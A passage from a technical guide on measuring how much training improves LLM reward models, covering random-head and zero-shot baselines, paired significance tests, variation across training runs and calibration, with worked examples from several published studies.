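|---|---|---|
| Language model with a new, random head | 50% on average | Training taught the model something |
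| Earlier scalar reward model | That model's own accuracy | The new data or settings helped |
| Language model that follows instructions, as a generative reward model | Its accuracy as a zero-shot judge | Training improved an ability it already had |
| Language model that does not yet follow instructions, as a generative reward model | Often low, because many verdicts are unreadable | A mixture of better judgment and learning the answer format |

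### Why a random head averages 50%

The head usually multiplies each number in the language model's representation, h, by the matching weight in a list, w, and adds the products to get the score, w · h. If d is the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's, the model orders the pair correctly when w · d is positive.

Reversing the sign of every weight in the head also reverses the sign of w · d for every pair. This swaps the correct and incorrect pairs, so reversing a head with 63% accuracy gives one with 37%. Developers normally draw the initial weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, which makes a head and its reversed version equally likely. If no scores tie, the average accuracy over all possible heads is therefore exactly 50%, however capable the language model is.

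A single random head can still score far from 50%. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 65% of pairs. A head whose weights happen to reward mainly length would score about 65%, and a head with the opposite weights would score about 35%.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each difference d is the sum of a common part, identical in every pair, and an individual part that points in a random direction. Let r be the size of the common part divided by the size of the individual part. If the representation has many dimensions, a random head's accuracy is approximately

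accuracy = Φ(r × g)

where g is a draw from the standard normal distribution, made once for each head, and Φ(x) is the probability that such a draw is below x.

| r | Accuracy of the middle two-thirds of random heads |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46–54% |
| 0.2 | 42–58% |
| 0.5 | 31–69% |

More test pairs would not narrow these ranges, because all the pairs share the same head. Two developers could both train models to 70% accuracy but report gains of 28 and 12 percentage points, only because their heads started at 42% and 58%.

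The better reference for accuracy before training is 50%. A developer can check this by running the language model over the test pairs once, saving the representations and trying a hundred random heads on them, which takes seconds. A wide spread in the heads' accuracies is also a sign that the pairs share a strong common feature. Some developers instead set the head's initial weights to zero, which makes every pair a tie, so the accuracy depends entirely on how they count ties.

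Beating 50% shows little in any case, since a rule that always picks the longer response can do it.

### Stronger baselines

Each of the following baselines rules out a different explanation for a trained model's accuracy:

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What a clear lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Always pick the longer response, or the shorter one if that works better on the training pairs | The model learned more than length |
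| Linear probe | Train only a linear head and leave the language model unchanged | Changing the language model itself helped |
| Zero-shot judge | Ask the untrained language model which response is better | Training added something that instructions alone did not bring out |
| Previous reward model | Score the pairs with the model now in use | The new model is worth adopting |
| Released reward model | Download a strong public model and score the pairs | Training a new model was worth the effort |
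| Shuffled labels | Repeat the training after swapping chosen and rejected at random | The accuracy comes from the labels and not from a bug |

The linear probe minimises the ordinary reward-model loss, −log σ(w · d), but adjusts only w. It measures how well a simple head can predict preferences from the language model's existing representations. It is not an untrained baseline, because it learns from the training labels. If the probe reaches 68% and full training reaches 70%, full training added only 2 points.

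Training on shuffled labels catches mistakes in the code. Suppose a bug adds an end-of-text marker to whichever response is in the "chosen" column, in both the training and test data. A model trained on shuffled labels could still learn to detect the marker and score nearly 100%. Without such a bug, shuffled runs should average about 50%, although single runs can differ from this for the same reason as random heads. This check will not find artefacts in the responses themselves, such as chosen responses being longer, because shuffling breaks their link to the labels.

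The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. On the Chinese legal pairs of LegalRewardBench, Huang and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and also, as zero-shot judges, the language models they came from:

| Language model | As a zero-shot judge | As a Skywork reward model | Gain over 50% | Gain over the zero-shot judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2% | 71.4% | 21.4 | 15.2 |
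| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% | 70.9% | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% | 28.1 | 2.4 |

Qwen3-8B gained the least from reward-model training relative to its own zero-shot accuracy as a judge, although it seems to have gained the most when the baseline is 50%. Its 2.4-point gain over the zero-shot judge may be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because only the zero-shot judge sees both responses at once, but it suggests that the language model could do most of what the Qwen reward model does on these pairs before training.

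Comparing a new reward model only with released ones doesn't show how much training improved it. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to list the differences between two responses before judging them. Their main comparison includes many released reward models but not the original Qwen3 models. It also includes five other judges built on Qwen3-8B, which scored between 78.3% and 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.1% for the new 8B model. Because all six share a starting model, the differences in score must come from their training data and methods, but the scores don't show how much any of them improved on Qwen3-8B.

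Baselines also become outdated. The general language models in the same comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Even if a reward model beats them, a developer in 2026 might do better by simply prompting a current model.

### Six simple rules from 2022

An early DeepMind study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), shows how to choose baselines that match a likely shortcut. The study aimed to have a language model write statements that people with different views could all accept. Participants in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, then rated candidate statements on a seven-point scale. The reward model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, took the question, one participant's opinion and a statement as input,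 and predicted how much that participant would agree with the statement.

Such a model could do well just by favouring statements that repeat the participant's own words. Five of the six baselines tested this possibility. One picked the statement most similar to the opinion according to tf-idf, which compares texts by their words and gives rare words more weight. The researchers tuned this baseline by varying the length of the phrases it compared and how common they had to be. Four others each picked the statement that scored higher on one standard measure of shared words and phrases (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L or BLEU). The sixth always picked the longer statement.

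Bakker and colleagues trained reward models in two rounds, on 6,639 pairs and then on 10,434, and both models beat all six simple rules. The second model was about 1% more accurate than the first, but they trained each model only once because of its size, so this small gain could be luck. The lead over the rules is better evidence that the models learned more than length and word overlap.

Two further baselines would have made the result more informative. Testing Chinchilla as a zero-shot judge would have shown how much it could predict before reward-model training. Giving the trained reward model a different participant's opinion would have shown how much its predictions depended on the individual rather than on a statement's general appeal.

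### Comparing representations before and after training

A probe can also show what training changed inside a language model. Huo and colleagues did this with their benchmark, MRMBench. They left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its representations to predict labels such as "harmful" or "harmless" for single responses. The easier version has two labels for each of the benchmark's six qualities.

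Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model trained from it, averaged 79.6%. In the harder version, with three labels for each quality, they averaged 62.0% and 67.0%. Huo and colleagues conclude that training on preference data helps a model represent human preferences.

The scores for the separate qualities suggest a narrower conclusion. Two unrelated reward models, RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B, have almost the same six scores in the easier version, though in a different order. The likeliest explanation is that their classifiers gave every response the more common label. If so, RM-Gemma-2B's scores show what a classifier could achieve without any useful information:

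| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B (probably the common label every time) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Average | 74.4% | 75.2% | 79.6% |

On this reading, only the harmlessness scores are clearly better than those from always giving the same answer. Training the reward model raised the harmlessness score by 10.5 points, which is good evidence that it changed how the model represents harm. The gains on the other five qualities mostly bring the classifier back up to the level of a constant answer. This reading is an inference from repeated numbers, and Huo and colleagues say that they balanced the labels. Still, it shows why a probe's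 accuracy should be reported alongside the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, which can be far above 50% for single responses.

It is also unclear whether the starting model was untrained. Huo and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under its ordinary name as a "baseline", but they also write that they trained the baselines as reward models on preference data. If they trained this one, the comparison is between two reward models and cannot show the full effect of training.

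### A large gain in PrivacyAlign

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured three generative reward models on the same held-out pairs before and after training. It collected preferences about AI agents that write emails and messages for a user. The agents can read the user's files and past conversations, so they may reveal something private. In one example, an aid worker asks for an email listing households that need food rations. One response gives their names, family sizes and registration numbers, while the other adds the children's medical measurements.

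The dataset has 1,350 pairs, with 1,150 for training and 200 for testing. It contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people. They marked whether each response leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better response or declared a tie, and explained their choice. Each test pair has at least three annotations. Two annotators agreed on preferences 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

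Language models wrote the scenarios and filtered the pairs. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if three large models all found both responses sensible and agreed that at least one response leaked, and at least two of the models preferred the same response. The filter probably removed many close calls, so accuracies on the remaining pairs may be higher than on an agent's ordinary output.

The researchers trained each model to say whether each response leaked and to score the pair from −2 to 2, where 0 means a tie. The results on the test pairs were:

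| Model | Preference accuracy, before → after | Leak accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% → 77.0% | 44.0% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% → 77.0% | 46.1% → 79.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52.2% → 83.0% | 48.5% → 82.1% |

Preference accuracy gains of 29 to 34 points are far too large to be explained by which 200 pairs were chosen for the test. The final accuracy of 83.0% is higher than the rate at which two annotators agreed, which is possible because the highest accuracy that noisy labels allow can exceed that rate.

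### What chance means when ties are allowed

Tamber and colleagues describe the untrained models as near chance. But a model can choose the first response, the second response or a tie, so chance accuracy depends on how the model guesses and on how many labels are ties.

The published agreement figures allow a rough estimate of the number of ties. An agreement of 78.1% and a kappa of 0.606 imply a chance agreement of about 44%. If the annotators chose the first and second responses equally often and the kappa treats a tie as a third option, about 6% of their answers were ties. With the same share among the test labels, the results of guessing would be:

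| Way of guessing | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose among all three verdicts at random | 33% |
| Choose one of the two responses at random | 47% |
| Always declare a tie | 6% |

All three untrained models scored above 33%, but Qwen3-4B scored below 47%. It may still have had some ability to distinguish the better response. A model that output a tie on 40% of pairs and picked the preferred response on 70% of the rest would score about 42%, almost exactly Qwen3-4B's score.

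Part of the gain may come from the model learning that people rarely declare ties. The prompt told it to give a score of 0, meaning a tie, when one response was unacceptable because it leaked and the other because it left something out. The annotators, by contrast, saw a warning if they declared a tie after marking the two responses differently. Another part of the gain may come from learning to write the verdict in the required format, which the training rewarded. Counting ties and unreadable answers separately before training would show how much each contributed.

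The leak accuracies have a similar problem. Annotators reported a leak in 57.6% of their judgments on the training responses, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably get more than half of the test responses right. All three untrained models did worse than that.

### When annotations in the prompt replaced training

Tamber and colleagues also used the untrained judges to train policies. When an untrained judge provided the reward, the policy became worse than it had been before training. For each training scenario, they then added to the same judge's prompt the two responses that people had already compared, along with all their labels and explanations. The judge used these as guidance to compare new responses to the same scenario.

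The results below give the share of the policy's responses on test scenarios that neither leaked private information nor left out anything important:

| Policy | Before policy training | After training with the trained reward model | After training with the untrained judge and annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

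The untrained judge with annotations gave the best result for all three policies, even though it was useless as a reward without them. Low zero-shot accuracy therefore shows only that a model judges badly with one particular prompt.

The comparison does not show that training a reward model is unnecessary, because the judge needs human annotations for every scenario it scores, while the trained model can score scenarios that nobody has annotated. The trained model learned from preferences and leak labels but not from the labels for missing information, and policies trained with it left out more information. The judges that graded the final responses also saw human annotations, which may have favoured policies trained in a similar way.

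The 200 test pairs cannot be used to measure how accurate the judge becomes with annotations, because the annotations would put the answers in its prompt. One solution is to show the judge annotations for only one response and ask about the other. Tamber and colleagues tried this with four larger judges on 30 pairs they had labelled themselves. With annotations, the judges' average agreement with those labels on leaks rose from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.54.

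### Making the comparison fair

Developers can easily make a zero-shot judge look worse than it is, which makes the gain from training look larger. They should test the judge on the same pairs as the trained model, with the same length limit, and in both response orders. A judge that always picks the first response scores 100% if the preferred response always comes first and 0% if it always comes second.

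Developers commonly combine results from the two response orders in one of two ways. Huang and colleagues average the two accuracies, so a judge that always picks the first response gets 50%. A stricter rule counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so that judge gets 0% and random guessing gets 25%. Averaging is better for comparisons with scalar models because it keeps chance at 50%. The stricter score is useful for seeing how much the order matters. The developer must use the same rule before and after training.

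The baseline judge should also have a good prompt. A trained model has seen thousands of examples of what the annotators like, so comparing it with a judge given one line of instructions is unfair. The developer should give the judge the annotators' guidelines, try several prompts on the development set, and run only the best one on the test set. If the trained model is allowed to reason before answering, the judge should be too.

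Prompt and reasoning settings can affect accuracy as much as a modest amount of training. Huang and colleagues gave all general language models one standard prompt and gave trained judges the prompts their developers intended. Letting the model reason first raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.1% to 74.9% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 76.6% to 75.7%. Making Kimi-K2.5 reason in English instead of Chinese lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 78.4%. A 2-point gain over a judge with one untested prompt is therefore weak evidence that training helped.

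Ties and unreadable verdicts need their own counts, since scalar models rarely produce ties and never produce unreadable verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 600 are right, 200 are wrong, 150 are ties and 50 are unreadable, and none of the labels is a tie:

| How the developer counts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ties and unreadable verdicts are wrong | 60% |
| Ties count as half right, unreadable verdicts as wrong | 67.5% |
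| Both count as half right | 70% |
| Only clear verdicts count | 75% |

The same judge could appear 10 points worse than a scalar model with 70% accuracy, equally good or 5 points better, depending on whether ties and unreadable verdicts are counted as wrong, counted as half right or excluded. Counting them as half right is fairest for the main comparison, because it gives the accuracy the judge would have on average if a coin toss settled every undecided pair. The developer should also publish the numbers of correct, incorrect, tied and unreadable verdicts. If training mainly reduces the unreadable ones, a clearer prompt or a second attempt might have done the same with almost no extra work.

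For many models, the developer can avoid unreadable verdicts by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next word, instead of letting it write an answer. This is especially useful for language models that have not learned to follow instructions. It works less well for models that reason before answering, because their verdict depends on reasoning they have not yet written.

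### When training has two stages

Some scalar reward models have already learned from preferences before they see the developer's own data. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this stage preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They built many comparisons from public websites, for example by pairing a highly rated Stack Exchange answer with a lower-rated one, and trained on these before using smaller sets of human preferences. They found that the extra stage let models learn more from a small amount of later data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also used this stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

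This procedure requires three measurements on the same test pairs. With invented figures, they might be:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with a new head | 50% on average |
| After preference-model pretraining | 61% |
| After training on the developer's own pairs | 70% |

The developer's own pairs added 9 points in this example, not 20. The middle measurement is meaningful because the head is no longer random by then, so the argument from symmetry does not apply. If the developer replaces the head between the two stages, the middle measurement has to use the old head.

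To measure how much the pretraining added to the final model's accuracy, the developer also needs to train a model on the same pairs without the pretraining stage. The 11-point figure does not measure this. If the model without pretraining reached 68%, the pretraining would have added only 2 points, because the model could learn most of the same things from the developer's own pairs.

Developers who continue training a released reward model on their own preferences are in the same position. Their starting point is the released model's accuracy on their test pairs. Reporting the gain from 50% would credit their own data with accuracy the released model already had.

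## Measuring the change after training

After training, the developer scores the same held-out pairs again, with the same prompt, length limit and rule for ties. Even a small change in these conditions can look like a change in the model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generative reward model's score on part of JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% when its answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, because some answers ended before reaching a verdict. A developer who applied such a limit only before training could report a gain of almost 5 percentage points that training did not cause.

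### Testing the difference on one set

Suppose a developer has 500 held-out pairs, all with different prompts, and gets these results:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong before training | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 340 | 160 | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. The 360 pairs with the same result both times don't help to show which version is better, so the test uses only the 140 that changed. If the two versions were equally accurate in general, each changed pair would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the developer would expect about 70 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual counts are from an even split:

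χ² = (newly right − newly wrong)² / (newly right + newly wrong) = (90 − 50)² / 140 ≈ 11.4

If training had not changed accuracy, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. When fewer than about 25 pairs changed, this approximation is poor, and the developer should instead calculate the exact probability of such a split by treating each changed pair as a fair coin toss.

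An interval shows how large the gain might be. If b pairs out of n are newly right and c are newly wrong, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(140 − 3.2) / 500 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 8 points plus or minus about 4.6, or roughly 3 to 13 points.

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of pairs widens the interval to plus or minus 5.9 points. Readers often have to use this wider interval because many papers publish only the two accuracies. Both intervals exclude zero here, but the choice matters more when few pairs change. If 25 pairs were newly right and 5 newly wrong, the gain would be 4 points. The paired interval would be plus or minus 2.1 points and the unpaired one plus or minus 6.0, so only the paired interval would exclude zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that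 paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

If a scalar reward model starts with a random head, its reference accuracy is 50%, so the developer only has to check that the interval around the final accuracy, 68% plus or minus 4.1 points, lies above 50%.

### When several pairs share a prompt

McNemar's test and the interval above assume that the pairs are independent. Four pairs from one prompt are not, because a model that learns what a good answer to that prompt looks like may get all four right at once. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

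1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, putting each one back, until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs from each drawn prompt and calculate the gain in accuracy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to compare language models that had answered each mathematics problem four times.

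Shared prompts can widen the interval a lot. With m pairs per prompt, the variance of the gain is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the changes in two pairs from the same prompt. If the 500 pairs came from 125 prompts, with four pairs each, and ρ were 0.3, the interval would widen from ±4.6 points to ±6.3. If the four pairs from each prompt always changed together, it would widen to ±9.2, and the interval around the 8-point gain would include zero.

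A generative reward model that judges each pair in both orders also produces two related verdicts per pair. The developer should resample them together and not count them as two pairs.

### What a small test set can resolve

Three of the models that Malik and colleagues tested all scored 41.9% on the 160 prompts for precise instruction following in RewardBench 2. The margin of error is about 7.6 points, so their true accuracies could easily differ by several points. Identical scores are unsurprising because each prompt is worth 0.6 points.

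For a comparison before and after training, the number of pairs needed depends on how many of them change. Let s be the share of pairs that change in either direction and d the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with the usual 5% test, the developer needs roughly

n = 7.85 × s / d²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. More exact calculations give:

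| True gain | Pairs needed if 10% change | Pairs needed if 28% change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 120 | 340 |
| 5 points | 310 | 880 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 5,500 |

In the example, 28% of the 500 pairs changed. If the same share changed in a set of 160 pairs, the developer could reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more. A result that isn't statistically significant on such a small set is therefore weak evidence that training failed.

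### Variation between training runs

All these intervals are for two particular versions of a model, so they show how much the measured gain might change with other test pairs, but not how much it would change if the developer trained again. A second run would start from different random values and use the training data in a different order, and its accuracy might differ by a percentage point or more.

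The distinction matters when a developer claims that a dataset or training method works. Suppose the true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. For the 500 pairs, the interval for the method's gain, based on a single run, would be plus or minus 5.0 points instead of 4.6. With 10,000 pairs, the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs would fall to plus or minus 1.0, but the combined interval would still be plus or minus 2.2. Adding training runs would then narrow the interval far more than adding test pairs.

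Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made an unusually thorough early study of this variation. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining data. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and their average accuracies on validation data from the same source as the training data were:

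| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 71.4% | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness of an assistant | 69.2% | 0.6 |
| Whether one text supports another | 91.3% | 0.5 |

The 25 models scored nearly the same on this measure, but their choices differed. When Eisenstein and colleagues had them pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on more than half the prompts, for both summaries and helpfulness. Some disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be equally good. But when one model picked a response, models with a different pretraining seed scored it significantly lower than models with the same seed did. Agreement fell further once a policy had trained on one model's scores.

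The models are old and small, but the finding still affects how developers should measure variation. Most developers can afford to repeat only the fine-tuning, which leaves out differences that come from pretraining. The same limit applies to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which compared ten heads on one shared Gemma-2B-IT model. The heads gave different scores to identical responses, and the researchers interpret this as real variation in the preferences the heads had learned. Some of this variation may be harmless, because a head can raise its scores for both responses to a prompt without changing their order. Measuring how the score difference within each pair varies would avoid this problem.

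More recently, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds on language models that do not score responses, keeping the data, settings, number of steps and benchmark the same. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote. Reward models may vary less, but a developer can find out only by training several.

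Three runs are a common compromise, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for their average is about plus or minus 2.5 times the standard deviation across runs, compared with 1.2 times for five runs.

A generative reward model's results can also vary without retraining. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one saved version of a language model twice on the same 500 mathematics problems and got 73.9% and 74.85%, because their software did not process batches identically each time. They therefore treated differences of 1 to 2 points as unresolved unless the paired interval excluded zero. A developer can measure this noise by running the same reward model twice before comparing it with anything else.

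### Choosing a checkpoint or seed

Reporting the best of several checkpoints on the test set inflates the gain, and the size of the effect depends on how often the checkpoints disagree. Suppose they all have the same true accuracy, and any two of them differ in whether they get a pair right on 10% of the 500 pairs. The part of each score that varies independently then has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the best score exceeds the true accuracy by an average of:

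| Checkpoints compared | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

McNemar's test does not correct for this, since it assumes that the developer chose the model without looking at the test results.

Picking the best of several seeds has the same effect, except that the winning run may really be better than the others. Its high score can therefore describe that one model accurately, but it still overstates how well the training method typically performs, because the next run will probably score closer to the average.

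Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and, for each combination of starting model and training data, published the RewardBench 2 scores of the best one across all settings and seeds. Some combinations had more attempts than others. The team did most of its search on an 8-billion-parameter model and tried only the best settings on 70-billion-parameter ones. This gave the small model more chances at a high score, but the larger models in the same families still scored 3 to 4 points higher with the same combined data, so the advantage of size is probably real. A half-point gap, such as the one between reward models built on two versions of Tulu 3 8B (68.2 and 68.7), could easily come from picking the best of several runs.

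Choosing on a development set avoids this inflation. If there is too little data for one, the developer can decide before training to use the final checkpoint. For a claim about a training method, the developer should report the average and spread of the results across all runs, including the bad ones.

### Reading the pairs that changed

The same overall gain can come from better judgment or from a new shortcut. In the example, the developer should read all 50 newly wrong pairs and a sample of the 90 newly right ones, and compare features such as topic, length and how strongly the annotators agreed. Suppose the lengths turn out like this:

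| | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 70 | 10 | +60 |
| Chosen response is shorter | 20 | 40 | −20 |

Training helped on pairs where the longer response was the right choice and hurt on pairs where it was not. Much of the 8-point gain on this test set probably comes from a stronger preference for long answers, so the gain could disappear on a set with shorter chosen responses.

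The reward model's ranking of some pairs will change by chance, because any two training runs will rank some close pairs differently. If the developer has trained with several seeds, the pairs worth reading are those that went from correctly to incorrectly ranked in most of the runs.

### SEAL: rewards before and after training on 160,800 pairs

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to Anthropic's widely used dataset of pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared two OpenAssistant reward models, each with 435 million parameters. Both were trained on three datasets of summaries, answers to questions and synthetic instructions, but only the later one was also trained on Anthropic's pairs.

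Accuracy on the 160,800 pairs was 57% for the earlier model and 74% for the later one. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". They also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the labels to work out which response it would prefer:

| Earlier model → later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
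|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, so the last column must describe only the remaining pairs. Among these, its labels usually matched the reward model's choices on pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training. This suggests that many of the human labels on those pairs were doubtful. Revel and colleagues also read pairs and found that the two responses were often indistinguishable. However, two language models can also make the same mistake.

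To see what the later model had learned to reward, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a response's score from its features:

score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each β, called a feature imprint, estimates how much higher a response with that feature scores than an otherwise similar response to the same prompt. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Other things being equal, the earlier model scored harmful responses higher, while the later one scored harmless responses much higher. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores cover similar ranges, so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain such a large change in the harmlessness imprint.

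Another of their measures, "reward shift," is harder to interpret. For each pair, they treated a model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses as the coordinates of a vector, then measured the angle between the two models' vectors. This angle depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which training leaves arbitrary. Adding the same number to all of one model's scores would therefore change the angle without changing any preference.

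Finally, the researchers had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The later model's accuracy on the rewritten pairs was 71%, 3 points lower. When rewriting made the chosen response less positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 13%. Testing this way whether a gain depends on tone takes few resources, and it would work equally well on held-out pairs.

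The main limitation is that the later model was trained on the pairs used to compare the models. The 17-point gain therefore measures how well it fitted its training data, not how well it would judge new pairs. The large dataset makes the accuracies very precise but does not solve this problem. A developer can use all the same measures on a held-out set, where a figure like the 8% of pairs that went from right to wrong would be evidence of errors on new data.

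### What accuracy misses

Accuracy can rise while a model's probabilities get worse. Suppose further training raises a model's held-out accuracy from 70% to 72% and its confidence on every pair from 0.70 to 0.95. Its average log loss then rises from 0.61 to 0.88.

For expected calibration error, which LeVine and colleagues used on translated pairs, a scalar reward model's confidence is the probability it gives the response it prefers, σ(|score difference|), which lies between 0.5 and 1. With N pairs sorted into bins by confidence, the formula is

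ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The trained model from the example might have these results, with three bins for simplicity:

| Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

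The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.062. The model is overconfident, especially when its confidence is close to 1.

Calibration error has two weaknesses. First, chance differences in each bin always push it above zero, so a perfectly calibrated model with ten bins of 50 pairs would still have an error of about 0.05. Second, a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing easy pairs from hard ones, for example if it is right 68% of the time and always reports 68% confidence. Evaluators should therefore also report log loss or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Both scores improve when a model is better calibrated and when its confidence better separates easy pairs from hard ones.

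The margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, helps identify confident mistakes. A margin below −2.2 means the model gave the rejected response a probability above 90% of being preferred. The developer can count such pairs before and after training. A larger average margin is not evidence of improvement, because training pushes scores apart and can make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

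### A judge whose calibration kept improving

Raj and colleagues at Gnani.AI trained a generative reward model to compare responses in Indian languages. The model writes a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking of the two. Training rewarded it for choosing the right response and penalised it for scores and rankings far from the labels. Raj and colleagues report that calibration continued to improve during training but accuracy did not.

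The training method suggests why. For each pair, the model wrote several verdicts, and training favoured the better ones. In 78% of cases, all the verdicts chose the same response, so a reward based only on the correct choice could not distinguish between them, but the penalty could because some scores were closer to the labels than others.

The measure of calibration is the total variation distance between the model's rankings and the labels. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model and the labels use each ranking, as a share of the total, so it is 0 if the model uses "slightly better" and "much better" exactly as often as the labels do. The distance fell from 0.327 to 0.083 without any loss of accuracy. The improvement is large, but the measure is weaker than calibration error because a model could use each ranking the right number of times and still apply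 it to the wrong pairs. Gemini Flash supplied the labels, so the result shows that the model's rankings became more like Gemini Flash's, but not necessarily more like people's.

The researchers kept the checkpoint from step 100 because later ones were worse on both calibration and accuracy. They used these results in choosing the checkpoint, so the results are development results rather than a final test.

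### Calibration with about 100 labels

A developer can often correct a model's probabilities without training it again. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, used Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability p with two fitted numbers, a and b:

calibrated probability = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

They applied it to a model with about 27 billion parameters that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. In one test the model had to say whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers used the original language model as an ordinary judge and read its probabilities from its next-token predictions. They repeated the test on 20 random splits, always fitting a and b on one half of the data and testing on the other:

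| Model | Calibration labels | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| FuturixAI's model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
| Ordinary judge | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary judge | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

Platt scaling with a positive a keeps everything in the same order, so it did not change ranking quality, which is the chance that a correct step gets a higher probability than an incorrect one. After calibration, the two models had almost the same calibration error, but this does not measure how well a model tells correct steps from incorrect ones. The ordinary judge was worse at this, so its Brier score was about 40% higher.

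Each of the 100 labels in this test covers a whole solution, which averages about five steps, so the fit used nearly 500 steps. The version that the researchers used to train a policy had 1,024 labels. A calibration works best on data like that used to fit it. A calibration fitted on mathematics problems reduced the error on code only from 0.162 to 0.142, while one fitted on 100 labels from code reduced it to 0.090. On mathematics problems that the policy mostly failed, the model gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

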